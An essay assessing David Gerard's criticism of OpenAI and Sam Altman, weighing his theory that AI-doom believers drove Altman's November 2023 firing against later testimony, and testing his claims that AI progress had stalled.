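# David Gerard's critique of OpenAI and Sam Altman

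## Who David Gerard is and how he came to write about OpenAI

David Gerard, born in Perth, Western Australia, in 1967, is a London writer and retired systems administrator who became known for criticising cryptocurrency. Since 2023 he has also criticised the artificial intelligence industry under the title Pivot to AI, at first with the journalist Amy Castor. He has criticised OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, since the first post. Gerard holds that believers in an AI apocalypse were behind Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, that Altman's talk of superhuman machines is salesmanship, and that the nonprofit meant to control OpenAI lost out to the company's investors.

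Gerard looked after Unix systems for a living. Gerard (2017) writes in *About the author* that part of the job was to follow new technologies and advise against the bad ones. He has also blogged about music since 2001. His first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), criticized bitcoin and the business around blockchains, the shared ledgers on which networks of computers record who owns which digital coin. He objected to the electricity they consumed, to how often thieves emptied the exchanges, and to "smart contracts", which he thought were neither smart nor contracts. The legal review site Jotwell praised the book's research. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's plan for its own currency, which Facebook later abandoned. The first book's blurb, reproduced on AbeBooks, describes blockchains as a "psychology story" rather than a technology story. Gerard approaches AI the same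 way, asking who is persuading whom and who gets paid.

### LessWrong and effective altruism

Gerard's other long-running quarrel, with the web forum LessWrong, matters more for OpenAI than the one with bitcoin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded the forum in 2009. Members of the community around it call themselves rationalists. They try to reason better about everything and worry in particular that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe out humanity. Gerard wrote thousands of comments on the forum and sat on the board of the foundation behind RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopedia whose writers have been rude about LessWrong for years.

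Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement whose members try to do the most good they can with each unit of money or effort. Some buy malaria nets, while others think that preventing an AI catastrophe comes first. Four months before he began writing about the AI business, Gerard argued in *Ineffective altruism* (2023) that the rationalists had more or less taken over the movement. He also credited Yudkowsky with naming it, though the usual account traces the name to a 2011 vote among organisers in Oxford. In an undated reply on social media, Gerard called it three or four movements in a trenchcoat, some of which do good work, and said that it needed to get rid of its "AI cultists".

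Gerard wrote the February 2023 post in response to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX three months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and shared the movement's concern about AI. FTX therefore connected two subjects Gerard had long covered, cryptocurrency and effective altruism, and when money and attention moved to AI, he had already written about the people involved.

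His opponents think he has a grudge. The pseudonymous blogger TracingWoodgrains, in a long history of Gerard's editing on Wikipedia, calls him one of the "longest-standing malicious critics" of both communities and accuses him of working behind the scenes to shape how the public sees them. Gerard had been a Wikipedia volunteer since the encyclopedia's early days, and was an administrator there until July 2025, when he resigned after other editors opened a petition to recall him. TracingWoodgrains admits to having strong opinions and being close to the story, and the essay argues one side. Still, Gerard had a low opinion of the rationalists years before he took an interest in OpenAI. As a result, he knows what they believe, but he also has a ready explanation for anything they might do.

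### Pivot to AI

The series began on 3 June 2023 with a post on Gerard's blog. Castor and Gerard (2023) wrote in *Crypto collapse?* that half of crypto was pivoting to AI and that, since crypto had gone quiet, they would try it themselves. They ended by promising to return to crypto next time. A second part followed on Castor's site in September. Altman's firing in November prompted two more within four days, one on Gerard's blog and then one on Castor's.

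Gerard and Castor wrote all four of these 2023 posts together, so the theory about Altman's dismissal is as much Castor's as Gerard's. The blog's byline for the June post names only Gerard, but the text opens with both names.

The separate site started in 2024. Gerard (2025) recalls in *CRYPTO INTERRUPT* that cryptocurrency had slowed almost to a halt that year and the two of them were bored with it. The Australian podcaster Stilgherrian introduced him as the newsletter's co-editor in October 2024, but in February 2026 described him as the person who produces it. Castor has not left altogether, as the *Pivot to AI* podcast credits her as co-writer of an episode of 28 May 2026 on how the sale of SpaceX shares to the public resembled a crypto fraud.

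By then Pivot to AI was a blog, a YouTube channel and a podcast with a new episode every weekday, most six to nine minutes long. The podcast's slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", reworks a sticker Gerard used to send his patrons, "Bitcoin: It Can't Be That Stupid".

Gerard's audience funds his work. His blog offers subscriptions at $5 and $20 a month, with a corporate rate of $100 "for your analyst newsletter budget", and every podcast episode comes with appeals for donations and links to branded shirts and mugs. He states that he holds no cryptocurrency and no stake in any blockchain company. He owes nothing to the companies he writes about, but he depends on an audience that comes to hear that AI is foolish, and he would risk losing its support if he changed his mind.

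### The comparison with cryptocurrency

Castor and Gerard wrote in June 2023 that "it's the same grift" and "frequently the same grifters." This combines several claims, some stronger than others.

Castor and Gerard pointed out that some venture capital firms that had backed crypto were moving money into AI. Sequoia Capital, which had published and then deleted an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried, now devoted its home page to AI. Paradigm, which had specialised in crypto, had expanded into AI. In September they added press figures showing that venture capitalists put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2023, while total venture funding fell to half its level of a year before.

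Altman is the best example of a promoter involved in both crypto and AI. Besides running OpenAI, he had co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency that people could claim by letting a device scan their eyes. There is less evidence that the wider workforce moved from crypto to AI. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that about 1,000 workers had left crypto for AI startups since ChatGPT appeared, and that about as many people had joined blockchain companies from other industries. Andreessen Horowitz is a large investor in crypto and has reason to play down an exodus, but a thousand people in three years is still far less than half the industry. However, the figures cover employees, and Gerard's complaint is mainly about the people who raise and spend the money.

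In 2017, as the price of bitcoin rose, struggling firms found that adding "blockchain" to their names could lift their share prices. In the second part of the series, Castor and Gerard (2023) recalled that Long Island Iced Tea's stock jumped 394% when it became Long Blockchain, and that the share price of Bioptix, a biotechnology company, doubled when it became Riot Blockchain. They wrote that the same was now happening with AI, but their only example of a new name was Hive Digital Technologies, a Vancouver company formerly called Hive Blockchain, which had dropped "blockchain" without adding "AI".

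Hive also had computing power to sell. Companies like it had "mined" the currency Ethereum, earning coins by running calculations on banks of video cards, until Ethereum changed its system in September 2022 and no longer needed them. Video cards of the same general kind can be used to train AI models, whereas an iced tea company had no comparable use for a blockchain. The miners' move to AI was partly a change of slogan, as Castor and Gerard say, and partly an attempt to find a new use for idle machines.

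The June post also treats "AI" as a marketing label, like "Web3", for unrelated technologies. Castor and Gerard list many of them, from the perceptrons of the 1950s to transformers and large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT. The label does cover unlike things, such as an old chess program and a chatbot, but the claim goes too far because several items on their list are closely related. A perceptron is an early neural network, a transformer is a later kind, and the large language models of the GPT series are transformers trained on text.

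The comparison is limited in what it can prove, even where the facts are right. Fortune (2026) says in an article about crypto that every new technology attracts swindlers, and that crypto attracts more than most because it deals directly in money. If so, finding swindlers around AI is a good reason to check what they are selling, but it doesn't show whether the product is worthless, since they would have turned up either way.

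The products also differ. Most people who buy a crypto token hope to sell it later for more, which works only as long as new buyers arrive. Someone who pays for a text generator gets text and can soon tell whether it is useful. The product fails if its output is wrong too often or costs more to produce than customers will pay. A sceptic about AI therefore needs evidence on accuracy, use and cost, and the history of bitcoin provides very little of it.

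Gerard has conceded a good part of this. The technology in AI "actually exists, actually does things", he said in March 2025, and he acknowledged that language models are surprisingly good at translation. But he maintains that an "infrastructure of grift" surrounds it, and that the people inside don't care what the technology is. If they thought they could build a bubble on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, he said, the result would look much like the present one. But ELIZA had been available for more than half a century and nobody built data centres for it. Investors may not care how a product works, but they usually care whether it attracts customers, and customers came to ChatGPT because of what it could do.

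### How he works

A typical post is short and sarcastic, but it links most of its factual claims to a news report, court filing or company document. For a March 2026 episode on OpenAI's announcement that it had raised $110 billion, the podcast notes list regulatory filings by Amazon and Nvidia and a statement from the Japanese investor SoftBank, as well as press coverage. Gerard also corrects himself in public. The June 2023 post has a note admitting that its first version misreported which software a Texas professor had used to accuse students of cheating.

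The same post shows the method at its best. That week newspapers were reporting that an American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he kept stopping it from destroying its targets. Castor and Gerard went through the versions of the story at *Vice*, which corrected it three times, and the clarification from the Royal Aeronautical Society, at whose conference an Air Force colonel had told it. The colonel had described a thought experiment as though his team had actually run the simulation.

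Castor and Gerard's jokes rest on a rule, "Always put functionality first", which means finding out whether a system works before discussing whether its use is ethical. They took it from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Raji's group collected cases of AI systems that organisations used even though they didn't work, and sorted the failures into types. They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to skip the question of whether a system works. People who debate whether a hiring program is fair, for example, assume that it can pick out good employees, and if it can't, that is reason enough to object to it.

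The rule is sound, but Gerard doesn't always follow it fully. The 2022 paper reports that deployed systems often fail, a finding about particular systems that doesn't settle how the next one will perform. Castor and Gerard add "Test and measure", but their early posts mostly collect embarrassing incidents, such as the lawyers who filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Such incidents prove that a system can fail but don't show how often it does, and each later model has to be judged separately from the chatbots of 2023.

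The satire also has a drawback, since it tends to mix fact and judgement in the same sentence. But Gerard consistently distinguishes the AI industry's cynics from its true believers, and he thought he saw both at OpenAI. He regards the promoters of AI as running a grift, but in the June post he makes a point of saying that Yudkowsky is no charlatan and means every word.

### OpenAI before November 2023

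Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders reasoned that somebody would probably build such systems, and that an organisation without shareholders could be trusted to do it more safely than one with them.

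Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm, a "capped-profit" company. Investors could take profits only up to a limit, which was 100 times their stake for the first investors. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company.

Microsoft became by far OpenAI's largest backer. Castor and Gerard write in *Pivot to AI* that it invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion over the following years, then pledged $10 billion more in January 2023, for a total of $13 billion. Part of the $10 billion was computing time on Microsoft's own servers, and OpenAI had not yet drawn all of it.

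These investments came with no seat on the board. In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Under the charter their primary duty was to humanity, and OpenAI had warned investors in writing that this duty came before any profit. The directors also chose their own successors. Four of the six could remove the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor, and on 17 November four directors voted to remove Altman.

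## Why the board fired Altman in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document that dismissed Altman, and they made it public the next afternoon. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. A day later Castor and Gerard wrote on Gerard's blog that they suspected the board had been taken over by believers in an AI apocalypse, who threw Altman out "for not being enough of a cultist". Several of the people involved have since testified under oath that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. Some of the directors did fear advanced AI and cared more about Altman's honesty because of it, but Castor and Gerard mistook that fear for the whole cause.

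### From the firing to the return

The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company immediately. Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision one minute before the public did. The news came half an hour before the stock market closed that Friday, and Microsoft's shares fell 2%.

Venture capitalists spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, he texted Murati to ask how the talks were going, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the messages from court exhibits. The directors had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to run the company. Employees refused to attend his first meeting.

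Later that morning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit there. By the afternoon 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Altman had his job back by Wednesday 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

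### The theory of 18 November

Castor and Gerard wrote that boards usually part politely with even a crooked chief executive, but OpenAI's board had all but called Altman a liar in a press release. Most people presumed that a scandal was about to come out, but Castor and Gerard suspected a simpler explanation. They wrote that Sutskever shared Yudkowsky's fears about AI, and that Toner and McCauley were effective altruists and so "part of the same cult". These three needed a fourth vote, and Castor and Gerard presumed that Sutskever had persuaded D'Angelo to join them. They described Murati, the new chief executive, as another Yudkowsky believer.

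Castor and Gerard wrote that Altman also believed in AI doom, but less than the other directors did. In their account, he had upset the others by chasing money with promises that OpenAI couldn't keep, at a time when its GPT models were "running out of steam". They also wrote that rationalists routinely call people who aren't persuaded by their arguments liars, so the board's charge of dishonesty might have meant only that Altman wasn't persuaded.

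The post links to press reports for the facts of the firing but offers far less evidence for its theory. Castor and Gerard give no source for the beliefs of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, for Altman's broken promises, or for the way rationalists use the word "liar". They quote a *Wired* article from September 2023, in which most of the OpenAI executives interviewed doubted that anyone could comfortably work there without believing that AGI was coming. But a person can expect AGI without expecting it to kill everyone. On Murati, they link to OpenAI's website and to a tweet in which Yudkowsky called himself "tentatively 8.5% more cheerful" about the company under her. The tweet shows Yudkowsky's opinion of Murati but isn't evidence of her opinion of him. Their account of D'Angelo's conversion is openly a guess. Castor and Gerard do write "we suspect" and "quite plausible", and don't pretend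 to have inside information.

Castor and Gerard also quote evidence against their own account. On the Saturday morning, OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap told employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Castor and Gerard then turn to the cult without explaining how a coup by people afraid of AI could have nothing to do with safety.

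The theory also has an internal difficulty. Directors who feared that OpenAI would soon build a dangerous machine should have worried about its success. If progress on the GPT models was slowing and Altman was overselling them, these directors had less reason to fear him.

### The post of 21 November

Three days later, Castor and Gerard had better reporting to draw on, but they wrote that nobody had revealed precisely why the board acted. They cited past and present employees who had told *The Atlantic* that the tension began with ChatGPT. Its success divided the company between idealists such as Sutskever, who feared AI, and Altman and Brockman, who wanted to release more products. Altman was also seeking money from SoftBank and Middle Eastern investors to start a chip company. Castor and Gerard still called the directors doomsday cultists, but they now based their theory on insiders' accounts.

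Most of this second post explains why the firing failed. Altman was the face of AI for venture capitalists, who "simply could not suffer the humiliation" of losing him. They talked of suing the board and tried to influence press coverage. Castor and Gerard advised readers who saw the phrase "multiple people familiar with discussions" to ask which faction those people belonged to. Sutskever had "already crumbled", and the staff letter completed the reversal. When Altman returned, Castor and Gerard added that venture capital had won.

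The investors didn't know the firing was coming, so their influence doesn't explain why the directors acted and only partly explains why they lost. Fortune (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati gave much the same reason for supporting Altman's return. Castor and Gerard joked about Sutskever's signature and didn't consider that he might have been trying to save the company.

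### What the directors meant by "candid"

The claim about how rationalists talk is the easiest part of the theory to check. If "not consistently candid" was only a rationalist way of saying that Altman didn't share the movement's beliefs, we would expect the directors to have had no specific deceptions in mind, and people outside the movement not to have made the same complaint.

Toner listed several deceptions by Altman in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said he had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, and had given inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety procedures. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that presented the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, more favorably than OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman was furious and began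 "lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024).

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gave more detail in *The Optimist* (2025), a book on Altman that draws on dozens of interviews. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's account, *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, a director stumbled on a problem with the fund in the summer of 2023, and the board took months to find out that Altman owned it. Altman said he didn't benefit from it. Another summary of the book, DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

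Some items on the list are more serious than others. Altman may not have thought ChatGPT worth reporting to the board, because OpenAI saw it as a low-key research preview built on a model that developers could already use. But Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, that the entire board had objected to the lack of notice. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so it is hard to treat her as a neutral witness in a lawsuit that Musk brought. She also does not fit the theory of a rationalist plot.

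In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland heard *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Murati's recorded evidence included the clearest example of what the directors were complaining about. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had not told her the truth when he said the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". She made sure the model went through the review anyway.

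The law firm WilmerHale had reached a related conclusion two years earlier, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it, so they had meant what they wrote about candour. The firm also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to reply, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only this summary, in the same announcement in which its new board expressed full confidence in Altman. The findings that favour him therefore deserve more suspicion than the one that supports his accusers, which the company had no reason to invent.

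Altman rejects the accusation. At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman disagreed with all four.

These witnesses are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, he said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had also repeated her claim that the startup investor Y Combinator once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked about it. When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said "It didn't occur to me" and added that he had since learned the importance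 of firsthand knowledge. The case against Altman is stronger on the startup fund and the safety approvals, which the directors discovered for themselves, than on his record at earlier companies.

### Murati, D'Angelo and the supposed bloc

Castor and Gerard were most wrong about Murati. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about how Altman ran OpenAI, which Field quotes. She objected to constant panic and changing priorities, and wrote that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI" and that Altman wanted to reach $100 million in revenue no matter how. It would be odd for a follower of Yudkowsky to complain that the company paid too little attention to its customers. In her testimony she called her criticism "completely management related" and said her issue was not safety but "Sam creating chaos".

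Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the directors counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement. Instead she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising "that she was the wind". Hagey, quoted in Manton (2025), explains that the board felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Murati. This is one reason the announcement gave so little detail. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, but Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", as reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

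D'Angelo seems to have done more than let Sutskever persuade him. Sutskever testified that it was "most likely" D'Angelo who asked him for screenshots, though the request may have come from all three outside directors. Sutskever had already told them what he thought of Altman, so he may well have influenced D'Angelo. But Al-Sibai reports that the other directors even worried that Sutskever might be a spy sent to test their loyalty to Altman.

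Another possible motive was D'Angelo's commercial rivalry with OpenAI. His company, Quora, had launched a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT in February 2023. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Brockman testified he had favoured removing D'Angelo from the board over the chatbot, or at least keeping him out of some board business. Nobody has produced evidence that the rivalry affected D'Angelo's vote.

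The three supposed believers also hadn't worked together for long. Sutskever said he rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before the autumn. He considered Toner's paper on Anthropic "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got that majority when several directors left during 2023.

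The claim about fundraising promises also lacks support. WilmerHale found that the board's decision did not arise from OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have not given overselling as a reason.

### How far fear of AI came into it

WilmerHale also ruled out "concerns regarding product safety or security" and the pace of development as causes. Taken alone, that would refute Castor and Gerard's theory, but Toner complained about false reports on safety procedures. Her complaint is consistent with WilmerHale's finding only if the danger of a product is a separate issue from the honesty of the person describing its safety checks. A director can object to being told that a committee approved three features when it approved one, without believing that any of the three was dangerous.

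The complaints about Altman's ownership of the fund and his campaign against Toner had nothing to do with AI. The false reports about safety reviews involved both candour and AI safety, which the nonprofit board existed to oversee. At least two of the four directors were also worried about AI itself. Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks, according to Fortune (2024), and Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes him as calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". McCauley told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher, as Piedmont Exedra reports. For McCauley, trust in Altman and AI safety were hard to separate, because the board could not supervise a technology it considered dangerous without information it could trust.

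The best evidence for Castor and Gerard's account comes from the days after the firing. That Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that no other director opposed it. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as he didn't have his "hand on agi". Few boards would have risked so much over a dishonest manager, but OpenAI's charter put humanity ahead of the company, and at least some directors seem to have taken that literally.

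Yet Sutskever, whom Castor and Gerard portrayed as the leading cultist, disagreed on both points. He was "very unhappy" about the merger and thought letting the company collapse would definitely not serve its mission. He had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. Less than a year later, he signed a letter to bring Altman back.

The choice of Shear also seems to support the theory. As Castor and Gerard pointed out on 21 November, Shear takes Yudkowsky seriously, appears briefly in his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, and had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. But the directors had reportedly first approached Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, neither of whom was an obvious choice for a board motivated by fear of such a catastrophe. Shear also denied that the board had fired Altman over a disagreement about safety.

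Like Gerard, the investor Peter Thiel saw Yudkowsky's influence at OpenAI. Shortly before the firing, he warned Altman over dinner that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff", according to The Decoder's account of Hagey's book. In *OpenAI #12*, the rationalist blogger thezvi calls Thiel's story paranoid and false, and unrelated to the firing except that such talk may have made Altman more suspicious of Toner. The staff letter calling for Altman's return also casts doubt on Thiel's estimate. Believers could sign it for other reasons, as Sutskever did, but if half the company had followed Yudkowsky, more than a few dozen people would probably have declined to sign.

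### Gerard's quarrel with LessWrong

Gerard had been at odds with the rationalists for years, and an obvious objection is that he saw them behind the firing because he was used to looking for them. The errors in the post all exaggerate the rationalists' influence. It wrongly describes Murati as a disciple and D'Angelo as a convert, and it repeats Gerard's mistaken claim that Yudkowsky named effective altruism.

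Gerard regards Altman as a salesman whose claims nobody should take on trust. When four people who had worked with Altman announced on 17 November that they couldn't rely on what he told them, one would expect Gerard to have welcomed it. But he and Castor disliked both sides and distrusted the accusers more. They explained the accusation away and ended with a backhanded defence of Altman.

Gerard's familiarity with the movement helped him and Castor see within a day that several directors took the danger of AI seriously, and the merger talks and McCauley's testimony support this. But they were wrong to infer that this belief was the motive for the firing. Murati made many of the same complaints about Altman without sharing the belief, and D'Angelo, who was not a doomer by Gerard and Castor's own account, voted with the other directors.

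## Altman's promises about AGI and safety

In their post of 18 November 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote that "the real problem" with Altman was that he promised things OpenAI could not deliver. They based this on three claims about the technology, namely that the GPT models were "just powerful autocomplete systems", that they needed hidden, badly paid workers, and that progress was "running out of steam". Reporters have documented these workers, but progress did not stall. The term "autocomplete" describes how a model learns but does not establish what it can learn to do.

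### Autocomplete

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts it to raise the probability of the token that did. Castor and Gerard were referring to this process in June 2023 when they called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". They reasoned that such a system has no idea of truth or falsity, so it produces right answers the same way it produces wrong ones. They also saw no reason to think that more data would make it think like a person.

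The point about truth holds up fairly well. Next-token training doesn't favour a true sentence over an equally common false one, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may invent less than they used to but still give wrong answers in polished, confident language. The point about thinking is weaker. A model can guess the next word of a nursery rhyme from memory, but to keep correctly guessing the last lines of unfamiliar calculations, it has to do the calculations or something equivalent. Only tests can show how well a given model does this.

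The label also fits OpenAI's later models less well. In September 2024 the company released o1, its first "reasoning" model. It still writes one token at a time, but OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out long chains of intermediate steps and training reinforces the chains that lead to correct answers. On problems with checkable answers, the model therefore learns to produce correct answers, not just likely text.

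In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The organisers set new problems each year, so the system could not simply have copied the solutions from its training data. A year later an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Even if these systems are autocomplete, that no longer implies much of a limit on what they can do.

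### The hidden workforce

In September 2023, Castor and Gerard described how workers in Kenya and other English-speaking African countries label data and improve chatbots' responses, one disconnected task at a time. Some work for Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Castor and Gerard drew on *New York* magazine, which had found a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts and used ChatGPT to hurry through $10 tasks, including one that involved grading another chatbot. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo had reported in *Time* that a contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to avoid such material.

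OpenAI has relied on this workforce, but Castor and Gerard also suggested that companies pay people in poor countries to "fake" the computing. One example was Facebook's assistant M, where people answered over 70% of the queries. Another was Kaedim, a startup that credited machine learning for 3-D models that human modellers made for $1 to $4 a job. In both cases, a person did the customer's job while the customer waited. OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi work on training and don't write ChatGPT's replies. Their low pay is a good reason to criticise OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether the product works.

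### "Running out of steam"

The September post listed several signs of a stall: OpenAI had taken three years to produce a successor to GPT-3, visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen 10% in June, and GPT-4 had turned out to be "eight instances of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat". The joke refers to an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 combined several networks and used only some of them for each token. Even if the report is true, GPT-4 could still be much better than GPT-3. The visitors later came back, and by August 2026 Altman was speaking of a billion ChatGPT users.

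Gerard made a more specific case in April 2024, in a post he wrote alone. He attributed it to a vision that "came to us in a dream", a joke to protect an informant, and added that several others in the field agreed. He wrote that hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, were getting worse, that AI companies had run out of clean training data, and that if they trained models on the output of other models, the results would "collapse into gibberish". He also criticized a *Financial Times* story published that day. Its headline announced that OpenAI and Meta were readying models capable of "reasoning", but according to the fifth paragraph, the companies were "just starting to scratch the surface".

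This was a fair reading of the article, but o1 came out five months later. The newsletter Understanding AI credits it with "a dramatic performance improvement over previous models". The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5*, thought the models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ball's comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the year he chose begins in the month of Gerard's post.

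Reinforcement learning also got around part of the data shortage. *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, had shown that models degrade when each generation trains indiscriminately on the output of the last. A reasoning model also learns from machine output, but a checker marks its attempts first, and training favours the successful ones.

Gerard was more accurate about hallucinations, at least for a while. In OpenAI's own tests in April 2025, o3, the successor to o1, made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. He and Castor were also right to doubt that size alone would be enough. In June 2023 they had mocked Altman for supposedly believing that bigger systems with more data would reach human-level AI. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks".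 Later that year, Understanding AI suggested that the reasoning method was reaching its limits too, though it said this was hard to know.

The capabilities of 2026's models show that Gerard's forecast of a stall was wrong. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman discusses how these models found critical security holes in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and describes OpenAI's experiments in proving hard mathematical results.

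His later work relies less on it. Gerard's episodes from late February and early March 2026 deal with funding rounds, water use, copyright and layoffs that he thinks companies falsely blame on AI. In one he calls Microsoft's Copilot "insecure and unhelpful". In May he covered OpenAI's possible stock-market listing. In April 2024 he had relayed the writer Ed Zitron's forecast that the bubble would last three more quarters. In February 2026 Stilgherrian described him as still waiting for it to burst.

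Gerard's complaint that the models aren't useful is stronger than his complaint that progress has stalled, because a model that wins programming contests may still be little help in an office. Altman partly concedes the point. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated how slowly companies and people change. He still copies and pastes from his email by hand, though he has OpenAI's agent, Codex, to do it for him. The upheaval he expected in 2023 is taking longer than he thought, which he attributes to habit and Gerard attributes to the product.

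### Altman's forecasts

Most of Altman's forecasts are too vague to fail so clearly. In a September 2024 essay on what he called the Intelligence Age, he wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Futurism pointed out that he had added "it may take longer", and estimated that "a few thousand days" could mean anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days. Counted from the essay, that means between 2030 and 2046.

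In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, called this a fresh pitch. Later that month rumours spread that the company had already built AGI in secret. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman then told his followers to calm down. Altman had helped start the rumours, but he would have let them spread if he had only wanted hype.

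In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which Gerard lists among the sources for his episode on water, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". By July 2026 he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagree in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. "Singularity" used to have a more definite meaning. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term in 2005, expected humans and computers to merge around 2045, about twenty years after Altman's claim.

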